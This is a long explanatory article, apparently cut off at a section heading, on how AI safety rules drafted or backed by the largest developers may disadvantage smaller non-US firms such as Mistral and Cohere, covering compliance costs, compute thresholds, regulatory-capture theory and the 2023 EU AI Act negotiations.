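# Smaller AI developers outside the United States and rules written by the largest firms

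## Who the smaller developers are and how a safety rule can favour large firms

A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models. Smaller developers train their own general models with far less money and computing power. Several, including Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France, are based outside the United States. Since 2023 governments have been writing safety rules for AI models, and the heads of the largest developers have proposed their own. Cohere, Mistral and some of their peers agree that AI needs rules but object when the largest American companies write them. They fear what economists call regulatory capture, in which a rule or a regulator comes to serve the industry it governs, or the strongest firms in it, instead of the public.

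### The companies

Mistral, a Paris company that started in 2023, raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by Samsung Electronics. The round valued it at more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. By February its annualized sales were over $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was aiming for $1 billion by December, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Many of its models are open-weight, meaning that Mistral publishes the trained numerical settings so anyone can download, run and change the model. Its customers include Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It sells them sovereign AI, which a country or company can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier.

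Keeping that promise requires hardware. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that Mistral borrowed €723 million from seven banks for a 44-megawatt data centre south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, and that it wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. Mistral also plans a much larger French campus of 1.4 gigawatts with Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX, due before 2030. The Decoder noted that in February some of Mistral's services still ran on American companies' servers.

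Cohere is older and sells almost entirely to businesses and governments. Toronto researchers with roots at Google founded it in 2019, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models (Goldman, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, 2026). On 29 October 2026 the company announced the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. In US dollars, that is $20.5 billion before the new investment, plus up to $5 billion from the round (Dina, *‘Frontier fatalism’*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Mistral's valuation converts to about $24 billion, so the two companies are similar in size.

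Cohere had $240 million in annual recurring revenue (income from continuing contracts) in 2025, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. Cohere (2026) reported that this revenue grew 165% in the year to September and that it had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier. The Canadian government is now a part-owner. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that the government will invest C$1.6 billion in stages, with job and revenue targets, and that Cohere will spend C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Cohere also promised to keep its headquarters in the country and to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

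In April 2026 Cohere announced a combination with Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known hope in AI, and the two signed a final agreement on 16 September. Both call the deal a merger, though a person familiar with it said that Cohere was buying the smaller firm, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha had already given up building frontier models, and it reported revenue of under €1 million for 2023. Aleph Alpha brings access to German public bodies and the backing of its shareholder Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and pledged €500 million and computing capacity. At the end of October the two companies were still completing the deal.

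Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes the FLUX models, which generate and edit pictures. FLUX 3, which Black Forest Labs (2026) announced in July, also learns from video and audio and can predict a robot's actions. The company raised $300 million in late 2025 at a valuation of $3.25 billion. It gives away open-weight versions for non-commercial use and charges large firms for a licence. Lazarus (2026) described this arrangement as a sales funnel in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable AI companies*. The company does not disclose its revenue, but Sacra, in *Black Forest Labs*, estimated it at $96 million a year as of August 2025.

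In Asia, former Google researchers run Tokyo-based Sakana AI, which is trying to build up Japan's AI industry, and the South Korean government is funding a large national programme. Goldman grouped Japan and South Korea with Canada and Europe as "middle powers", advanced economies that want a share in AI without depending wholly on American or Chinese suppliers.

None of these companies is small by ordinary standards, but they are tiny beside the largest developers. OpenAI plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure over four years, according to IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026). At that pace, it would spend the equivalent of Cohere's whole commitment to Canadian computing up to 2030 in about three and a half days. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly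 $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. That valuation is around seventy times that of either Mistral or Cohere.

### What they accept and what they dispute

Gomez stated the position most plainly in September 2026, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them", who takes part and whose interests they protect. Two days later he told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks are real and that the answers should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry and with global coordination (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

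Two other camps attacked the largest developers' proposals in the same weeks, but for largely different reasons from Gomez's. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, said that the leading companies need no permission to slow down and that liability law already makes them pay for badly behaved models. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, set out both views in an opinion column in The New Indian Express. Gomez does not deny the danger, as Trump did, or the need for new rules, as Sacks did, although he praised Trump's opposition to letting the industry regulate itself.

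In June 2023 Gomez dismissed public debate about human extinction (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). The dangers he named in 2026 are failures in banks, telephone networks and defence ministries, and cyberattacks that get cheaper faster than defences improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justifies his own proposals partly by the chance that people lose control of AI systems altogether. The argument about who should write the rules may therefore also be about what the rules are for, which a fairer drafting committee would not settle.

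### How a rule can favour the firms that wrote it

A rule can make AI safer and still help the companies that drafted it. It can help them through its compliance costs, its thresholds, the membership of the body that sets the requirements, and its limits on speed.

The simplest way a safety rule can favour large firms is through cost. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a developer has to write the safety policy, run the tests, keep the records and pay the outside assessor whether it has 300 customers or many millions. Suppose a rule requires every developer to run a compliance programme that costs €20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with €20 billion in revenue, but 10% for a company with €200 million, which is near Cohere's 2025 revenue. Many young companies also have no profit to pay it from.

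The result depends on the design of the rule, as three variants of the same invented case show:

| Design of the rule | Company with €20bn revenue | Company with €200m revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Same programme for everyone | €20m (0.1%) | €20m (10%) |
| Exemption below €500m revenue | €20m (0.1%) | nothing |
| Duty in proportion, at 0.1% of revenue | €20m (0.1%) | €0.2m (0.1%) |
| €2m minimum plus 0.09% of revenue | €20m (0.1%) | €2.2m (1.1%) |

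An exemption removes the disadvantage entirely, but only while the smaller company stays below the threshold. The year its revenue passes €500 million, it owes the full €20 million, or 4% of its revenue, which gives it a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger firm. A scaled duty avoids this jump in cost, but the cost of a safety test depends on the model, not on its developer's revenue. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes about the same work at Mistral as at OpenAI. If the smaller company pays a hundredth as much, either it does less testing or someone else, probably the taxpayer, pays the difference. If its model is as capable as the large company's, less testing leaves the public with the same danger and less knowledge of it. An exemption may also fail to help in practice, since a bank that buys from an exempt developer can demand the same paperwork by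 contract.

*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or five-sixths of Cohere's recurring revenue in 2025. A company with fewer models and users would need much less assessment, so the sum is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate of what Cohere would owe.

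Thresholds and tests can also favour large firms, though less visibly. Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), to decide which models carry stricter duties. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, those that can do many different tasks and go into many products. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A high threshold helps smaller developers by leaving them out, but it stays fixed while chips improve. By a rough calculation, Mistral's 13,800 chips near Paris could pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten days if they did nothing else, assuming 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip and a third of that achieved in practice. A threshold that once covered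 only the leading developers will in time cover those behind them too, after the leaders have had years to build their compliance departments.

The content of a test can matter more than its threshold. Suppose a rule requires developers to monitor how people use a model and to cut off those who misuse it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on servers they control, so they can do this and largely do it already. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and Cohere installs its models on customers' own computers so that nobody outside can monitor their use. Tests designed around chatbots and hacking would miss most of the harm that Black Forest Labs' picture and video models could do. Sinha, in The New Indian Express, described a related effect. If every model with a given capability must carry a given certificate, companies tend to stay in the ranking they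 held when the rule took effect. Defenders of such tests can reasonably answer that weights nobody can recall may be more dangerous, in which case the rule burdens open-weight developers more because their models pose more risk.

A safety rule can also favour large firms if they help write it. A standards body writes common technical requirements and may test products against them. In the EU, a code of practice sets out one accepted way for model developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. People who take part in the drafting can propose what their own company already does, hear of changes early, and argue over a definition for months. A company with 800 employees can spare few of them for this work. An antitrust waiver, which lets competitors coordinate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid, makes being left out matter more, because the firms inside the agreement could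 then set terms that those outside must accept.

The same worry applies to assessors. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within an AI company with access like an employee's, and he compares them to bank examiners. Sinha objects that a bank examiner works for the banking supervisor, whereas the AI company would invite the evaluator, sign the contract and keep some power to redact. But the largest developers know most about how the most capable models fail, so a body without them would write worse tests. Published criteria, open membership and public funding reduce the advantage of having a seat on the body while keeping the developers' knowledge available to it.

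Limits on pace are the most disputed of the four, and whether they protect a lead depends on their form. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader trains its models with 100 units of computation and a follower with 10. Under a fixed ceiling of 100, the leader can't grow, and a follower that triples its computation every year reaches 90 after two years, which nearly closes the gap. If the rule instead lets each firm at most double its computation every year, and both do, the leader has 800 after three years and the follower 80. The ratio is still ten to one, and the follower can't catch up because it can't grow faster than the leader. This is a plausible concern for Mistral, which plans to go from 44 megawatts at its first site to 200 across Europe in under two years. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies agree limits on the rate of progress, which is closer to the second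 kind of limit. Sinha added that the chip controls Amodei wants against China would also slow any country in third place, including India.

### The theories behind the suspicion

When several heads of AI companies endorsed Amodei's call, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Economists have studied a version of that question for half a century, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from three papers.

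George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. Politicians can offer the state's power to compel people, and the industry can supply the votes and money they need. He expected an industry to seek subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitutes, and fixed prices. The public usually loses because each citizen's share of the cost is too small to be worth fighting over, while each firm's share of the gain is large. His evidence included the limits that American states placed on truck weights in the early 1930s. These limits tended to be looser where farmers depended on trucks and stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks.

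Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will press for controls on entry and that the resulting rules will suit them. Costly rules passed despite their opposition would count against the theory, as would a regulator that punishes them. Sinha cited the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March 2026, arguing that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. This is only limited evidence against the theory, since the Pentagon buys AI and does not set safety rules for it, and a company can be in dispute with one part of a government while influencing another. Stigler's own paper contains a better objection to the simple prediction. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would suggest, because they too have votes and friends, and he cited the generous shares that small American refiners received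 under oil import quotas. If he was right, smaller AI developers should often win exemptions, as well as subsidies, which he listed first among the benefits industries seek from government. The Canadian government did award Cohere up to C$240 million for computing capacity in 2024.

In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman used a model of a dominant firm and its smaller competitors to explain why a company might welcome an expense. If something raises everyone's costs but raises the competitors' costs more, the competitors sell less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains whenever the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. For example, if a rule adds €1 to its cost of serving a customer and €4 to a rival's, and the price rises by €2, the dominant firm makes €1 more on each customer without any rival having to go out of business. This is cheaper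 and quicker than selling at a loss to drive rivals out.

So a company's willingness to bear a cost proves nothing about its motives, contrary to what Trump's question implied. However, a fixed bill such as the €20 million above does not by itself raise prices, so it helps the dominant firm only when a rival leaves the market or decides not to train its next model. The theory also requires the firms to compete for the same customers. If a French ministry refuses to buy American software, OpenAI gains little when Mistral has to charge that ministry more. Evidence that a rule exempts smaller developers, or costs the largest ones more per unit, would count against the theory in a given case.

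Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in American regulatory agencies, published "Bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from them because the legal shops were shut. Politicians could please both groups by using the Baptists' moral arguments. Yandle predicts that rules last when they have both moral and commercial support, and that the commercial supporters will care most about the details. A standard example is the 1977 revision of the US Clean Air Act, which in effect made new coal plants install expensive equipment to clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups supported it, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to producers of low-sulphur coal.

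Yandle's argument doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong. Drink may do harm on Sundays, and AI may be as dangerous as Amodei believes. Anthropic fits both roles, since many of its staff sincerely fear what they are building and the company stands to profit from some of the remedies. Looking for the true motive is therefore not much use, and the form of the rule is a better guide. The bootlegger explanation becomes much weaker if a large developer supports a version that exempts smaller companies, opens the standards body to them and lets them catch up, and stronger if the developer supports the safety aim but resists each of those changes without a safety reason.

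It is fair to check smaller developers' arguments for commercial self-interest too. Cohere and Mistral argue publicly that no country should depend on a handful of American companies, and they sell their own products as a way to avoid that dependence.

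## 2023 and 2024: European developers and the EU AI Act's rules for general models

The first large dispute over these questions came in 2023, when the European Union was finishing its AI Act. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, then Europe's two best-known developers of language models, argued that the law should regulate only the products people build with models. France, Germany and Italy adopted this position, and for a few weeks it looked as though the law might fail.

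### How general models entered the draft

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, so a tool for law enforcement would face strict requirements and a harmless one very few. That left a gap, because a general model has no particular use until someone builds a product on it. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, France itself proposed filling the gap in May 2022 with rules for these models whatever their use. France was then chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws.

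The question of whether the AI Act should regulate general models became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2023 report backed by more than 50 experts and institutions, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued that some harms happen while a company is developing a model, such as privacy violations in collecting training data, and that rules on later uses come too late to prevent them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a text that covered all "foundation models", the usual name at the time for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

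Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Several governments thought Parliament's version was too broad. The Commission suggested a compromise with two tiers, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

### The breakdown of November 2023

In the second week of November, at a meeting of a technical committee of the Council, Germany, France and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives walked out two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said in an interview that as he left the room he would have put the chance of success at 0% or 10% (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).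 Time was also short, because Europe was due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024 and a law not passed by then might have been delayed until 2025.

The governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative, "mandatory self-regulation", on 18 November in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Every developer of a foundation model would publish a model card, a data sheet with details such as the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), the intended uses, the known limits and the results of safety tests. Codes of conduct would cover the rest, and a governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. They could be introduced only if developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period without correcting themselves, and only after a study of how best to respond.

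The three governments also rejected the two-tier approach, even though a stricter tier for the most capable models would have fallen almost entirely on American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large ones. An exemption saves a small company money, but it also gives a bank or a ministry reason to think that nobody has checked the product. If a company sells mainly to such customers, the lost sales could cost it more than complying with the rules.

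Parliament reacted angrily. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told a reporter, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already said he did not want to hand the question to a later body, though he could see that doing so might end the deadlock.

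On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise, a weaker version of its two tiers in which the most powerful models would face only a non-binding code of conduct beyond the basic duties. By the end of the month it had another text, which required the makers of especially powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) called this text far weaker than Parliament wanted and expected the talks to slip into 2024.

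### What the two companies asked for, and through whom

Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, said at an October 2023 event that "use cases" needed regulation and "foundational technology not at all". On the same panel, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, made the fixed-cost argument, warning that the Act could impose duties that very large companies could handle and smaller ones could not. He gave Aleph Alpha as his example. Arthur Mensch of Mistral went further and told TIME that regulating applications was, in Europe, "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture".

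Aleph Alpha and Mistral had unusually good private access to officials. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including some with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August Andrulis attended a cabinet retreat and met the entire government. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha asked for what Andrulis also requested in public, that the law regulate applications and not models. Mistral had only 22 employees, but about two months after its founding its representatives were discussing generative AI with Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department.

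Mistral's most important contact was Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing in the lower house of the French parliament. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that he ran Mistral's relations with the EU from an office it opened in Brussels that summer. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the European Parliament's text would leave Europe behind the United States. In October he said the Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mensch also sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

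French senators and others criticized the arrangement. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister at the time, replied that ruling out conflicts of interest was the authority's job, and that the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest (PYMNTS).

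O's views are less clear than either side suggests. As a minister in 2022, he told a New York audience that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe had to go its own way. Testifying under oath in May 2026, he said his positions had not changed at all. The two statements are consistent if he meant rules for uses of AI, and at the hearing he called for stricter rules on AI products for children, the business he is now in. He also said that the provisions he objects to entered the draft in September 2023, but Parliament had voted for rules on models in June, and his open letter attacked them that same month. France had itself proposed regulating general models in the month he left office.

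It is unclear whether the lobbying decided the French and German position. Corporate Europe Observatory says it "tipped the scales". The strongest support for this is that what the governments wrote matched what the companies had asked for, down to the claim that the risk lies in the application and not in the technology. Stanislas Polu, founder of another French AI company, Dust, marvelled that he could say something one week and hear the state announce it the next. He had dined with President Emmanuel Macron at an event to which Mistral was also invited. But both governments already had their own industrial reasons to want the same thing. In 2023 Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions", and Germany said it would nearly double its public funding for AI research to almost €1 billion over two years. The companies may have been supplying arguments that ministers were already looking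 for.

### Uses or models

In a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) copied onto his blog, Mensch argued that people can write malware in the programming language C, yet governments ban the malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate C. He called a language model an "engine" that likewise does no harm until someone uses it. O made much the same argument to the French deputies in 2026, saying that the law forbids hitting people with hammers but does not regulate hammers themselves. He added that the same powerful model could be used to study clouds for the weather service, help a laboratory find medicines or talk to children, and that only the last use worried him.

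Rules for uses have real advantages. They can draw on existing laws for medicine, lending or policing, they apply only where a harm is possible, and they let a small developer stay out of regulated fields if it can't afford to comply. But the comparison with C is weaker than it looks. Someone writing malware in C has to supply the knowledge of how to attack a network, whereas a trained model may already contain that knowledge and may act on it when a user asks. The model's developer chose the training data and can test for this ability before release, while a ban on malware takes effect only against someone the police can find. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning O, answered that a hammer doesn't choose where it strikes. She was thinking of the algorithms that pick what people see on social networks, but her reply applies at least as well to AI agents that choose their own steps.

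Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, made the more practical objection in an opinion article, *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* (2023). She argued that if the law exempts models, the financial and legal burden moves to the start-ups that build on them, and those firms have neither the ability nor the money to change the underlying model. She pointed out that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, wanted the Act to regulate foundation models.

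In a hypothetical case, 500 small firms build products on one model, and a proper test of whether it leaks personal data costs €200,000. The total cost is €200,000 if the developer runs the test once and shares the result, but €100 million if each firm has to run it, and a firm that finds a fault still can't repair the model. The real difference would be smaller, since the developer would pass some of its costs on in its prices and each firm would have to test its own product anyway. Small companies were on both sides of this argument, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha were small compared with OpenAI but large compared with most of the businesses that might use their models.

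Voss, whose party was not hostile to business, rejected the three governments' paper because, he wrote, even a minimal code of self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other firms, which Parliament was already asking for. If he was right, the dispute was about whether anyone could enforce those duties. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus also voiced concern about weakening the rules for models. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, publicly accused Mistral of lobbying for its own interest.

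The three governments' plan would also have exempted the companies that Mensch said he feared from duties on their models. As Meyer noted, the law would have covered ChatGPT as a product but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. Mensch's point about capture holds only if duties on models would have hurt Mistral more than OpenAI, which depends on how the law divides those duties between large and small developers.

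### The compromise, article by article

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It kept binding rules for models and it kept the two tiers. The Act as adopted in 2024 contains these provisions:

| Article | Whom it concerns | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Developers of the most capable models | Classes a model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them above 10^25 FLOP of training |
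| 52 | Developers whose model meets that test | They must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model carries no systemic risk |
| 53(1) | Developers of all general-purpose AI models | They must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| 53(2) | Developers of open-source models without systemic risk | Frees them from the first two of those four duties |
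| 54 | Developers outside the EU | They must appoint a representative inside it |
| 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | They must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |
| 56 | All of the above | Provides for codes of practice that show one way to comply |

The basic duties in Article 53 are light. A legal commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) called them "extremely weak", mere transparency with some limited provisions on copyright. The second duty addresses part of the complaint about small firms. It requires developers to give information and documentation to anyone who intends to build the model into a product, according to *GPAI models*, an unofficial copy of these articles. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that companies that only experiment have no such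 duties, because the Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market.

The open-source exemption was valuable to Mistral, whose early reputation rested on models that anyone could download. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of its training data, and it loses the exemption if the model carries systemic risk. The licence must also let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't meet that condition, so the versions of FLUX that Black Forest Labs gives away on those terms would probably not count as open-source under the Act, even though their weights are public.

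Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model has an equivalent impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list of factors in the Act's Annex XIII, which starts with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. The factors also include the number of users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses there can use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the guidelines in which the Commission confirmed this.

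The maximum fines, however, are higher for small developers relative to their revenue. Under Article 101 of the Act as adopted, a model developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue (3%) and €15 million for one with €200 million (7.5%). Regulators can impose smaller fines.

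Both companies said they could live with the result. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called the current version "fine" after improvements "on the finish line", in remarks that Corporate Europe Observatory collected. Aleph Alpha's statement was more reserved and called the requirements for general-purpose models demanding. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the law was premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. The dispute then moved to the code of practice and to a campaign for delay.

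The negotiators dropped most of the binding obligations that Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. But they also adopted a two-tier system with fines, although the three governments had asked for no two-tier system and no initial sanctions. This record is more mixed than Corporate Europe Observatory suggested when it described the outcome as capture of the policy-making process by European start-ups together with the big American companies. Developers just behind the leaders gained most clearly. They received a light regime, a partial exemption for open models and a threshold that almost no model then reached. This is roughly what one would expect from Stigler's remark about the political strength of small firms.

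### How far the threshold reaches

According to Verfassungsblog, GPT-4 was the only model that outsiders were fairly sure had passed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, though Google's Gemini and one or two others may have as well. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros, using an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI. That is a lot for a new company, but Mistral had already raised several hundred million.

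A standard approximation shows how close it was. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. Two of the six come from running the text through the model, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working backwards to find how each parameter should change. So the total is about:

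6 × parameters × training tokens

In July 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. It did not publish the number of training tokens. If one assumes 15 trillion, about what Meta disclosed for its Llama 3.1 models that same month, the result is:

6 × (123 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate puts Mistral Large 2 just above the threshold of 10^25 operations, but the result depends entirely on the assumed number of training tokens. At 13.6 trillion tokens the model would be at the threshold, and at 10 trillion it would be about a quarter below it. Epoch AI's own estimate, in its public database, is also above 10^25. Mistral Large 2 is therefore the European model most often thought to have crossed the threshold, though Mistral has not published a figure that would confirm this. Outside Europe, Cohere is in a similar position. Its Command A model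 has 111 billion parameters and would reach the threshold at 15 trillion tokens.

Within about seven months of the deal, a threshold that had covered only OpenAI and perhaps Google probably also covered a French company with a small fraction of their money. By February 2025 Epoch AI had counted several flagship systems above it, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

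Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses about 41 billion at a time, so it would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A newer and much larger model could therefore fall below the threshold that its predecessor exceeded. Verfassungsblog had warned in 2023, with Mistral's early models in mind, that developers were getting more ability out of less computation. This gives regulators a reason to care about the power to designate models below the threshold, but that power also creates uncertainty for small developers, who cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will use it.

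In May 2026, Mensch gave the French inquiry a rare figure for the burden of crossing the threshold. His compliance team has five people, in a company of about 1,000, and they handle data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act. He called this annoying but bearable, and said it would deter founders who had not yet started (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). O agreed the next day that the threshold was no problem for a company that had raised as much as Mistral, but said it burdened small newcomers. However, the stricter duties apply only once a developer spends tens of millions of euros on one training run, so very few newcomers will face them soon. The Act requires a developer above the threshold to notify the Commission but not to get permission to train, although O told the deputies that it must seek authorisation.

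O proposed instead to set the stricter duties by risky use or by number of users, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms. This would reflect the size of the business better than computation does, and a new firm would not face the stricter duties until it had customers. But an open-weight model with few registered users can still be dangerous, since anyone can download and run it without being counted in the developer's statistics.

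### Microsoft's deal with Mistral

On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. As TIME's *Mistral AI* describes, Microsoft would invest €15 million, offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers and give Mistral access to its computing resources. Microsoft was already the main backer of OpenAI. Mensch had presented Mistral's position as a defence against American capture of the rules, so the news embarrassed the politicians who had supported that position.

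Critics then accused Mistral, a European champion, of having served an American company's interests. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had covered the negotiations closely, asked whether the partnership was already in preparation while Mistral was lobbying. He reported that many people involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft, Google and the other large companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft in breach of its lobbying rules. The Commission said separately that it would look at the partnership under competition law.

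The suspicion was partly correct. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the talks had taken "some months of work". They were therefore under way while Mistral was lobbying for weaker rules, and the lawmakers it lobbied then had no way of knowing about the talks. Mistral should probably have told them, since it was arguing that its independence from the American companies justified favourable treatment.

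But an overlap in time is not evidence that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral had an obvious motive of its own, and O was publicly attacking rules for models in June 2023, about eight months before the partnership. Microsoft's investment was small compared with the hundreds of millions Mistral had already raised. In May 2024, Britain's competition authority concluded that the deal did not give Microsoft enough influence over Mistral to justify a merger investigation.

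Mistral has answered doubts about its loyalties by stressing who owns it. In 2026, Mensch told the French inquiry under oath that American venture funds held less than 30% of the company, that he would gladly have taken European money had there been any, and that Mistral turns down offers to buy it. He was answering a question about a possible American takeover, and Mistral's ownership doesn't settle whether it discussed the Act with Microsoft in 2023. If the three governments had got their way, Microsoft's main partner, OpenAI, would have benefited by avoiding binding duties on GPT-4, regardless of who owned Mistral or whether anyone at Microsoft had asked it for help.

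## July 2023 to February 2026: company pledges and the AI summits

In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating a law, the White House announced that it had secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, invest in security, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. Some were already doing parts of this. OpenAI, for example, had asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it that March.

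Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Only Cohere and Stability AI, a British maker of image models, were based outside the United States. The eight companies' promises mirrored the July ones, so Cohere accepted terms that seven American companies had already agreed with the White House.

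### The Frontier Model Forum

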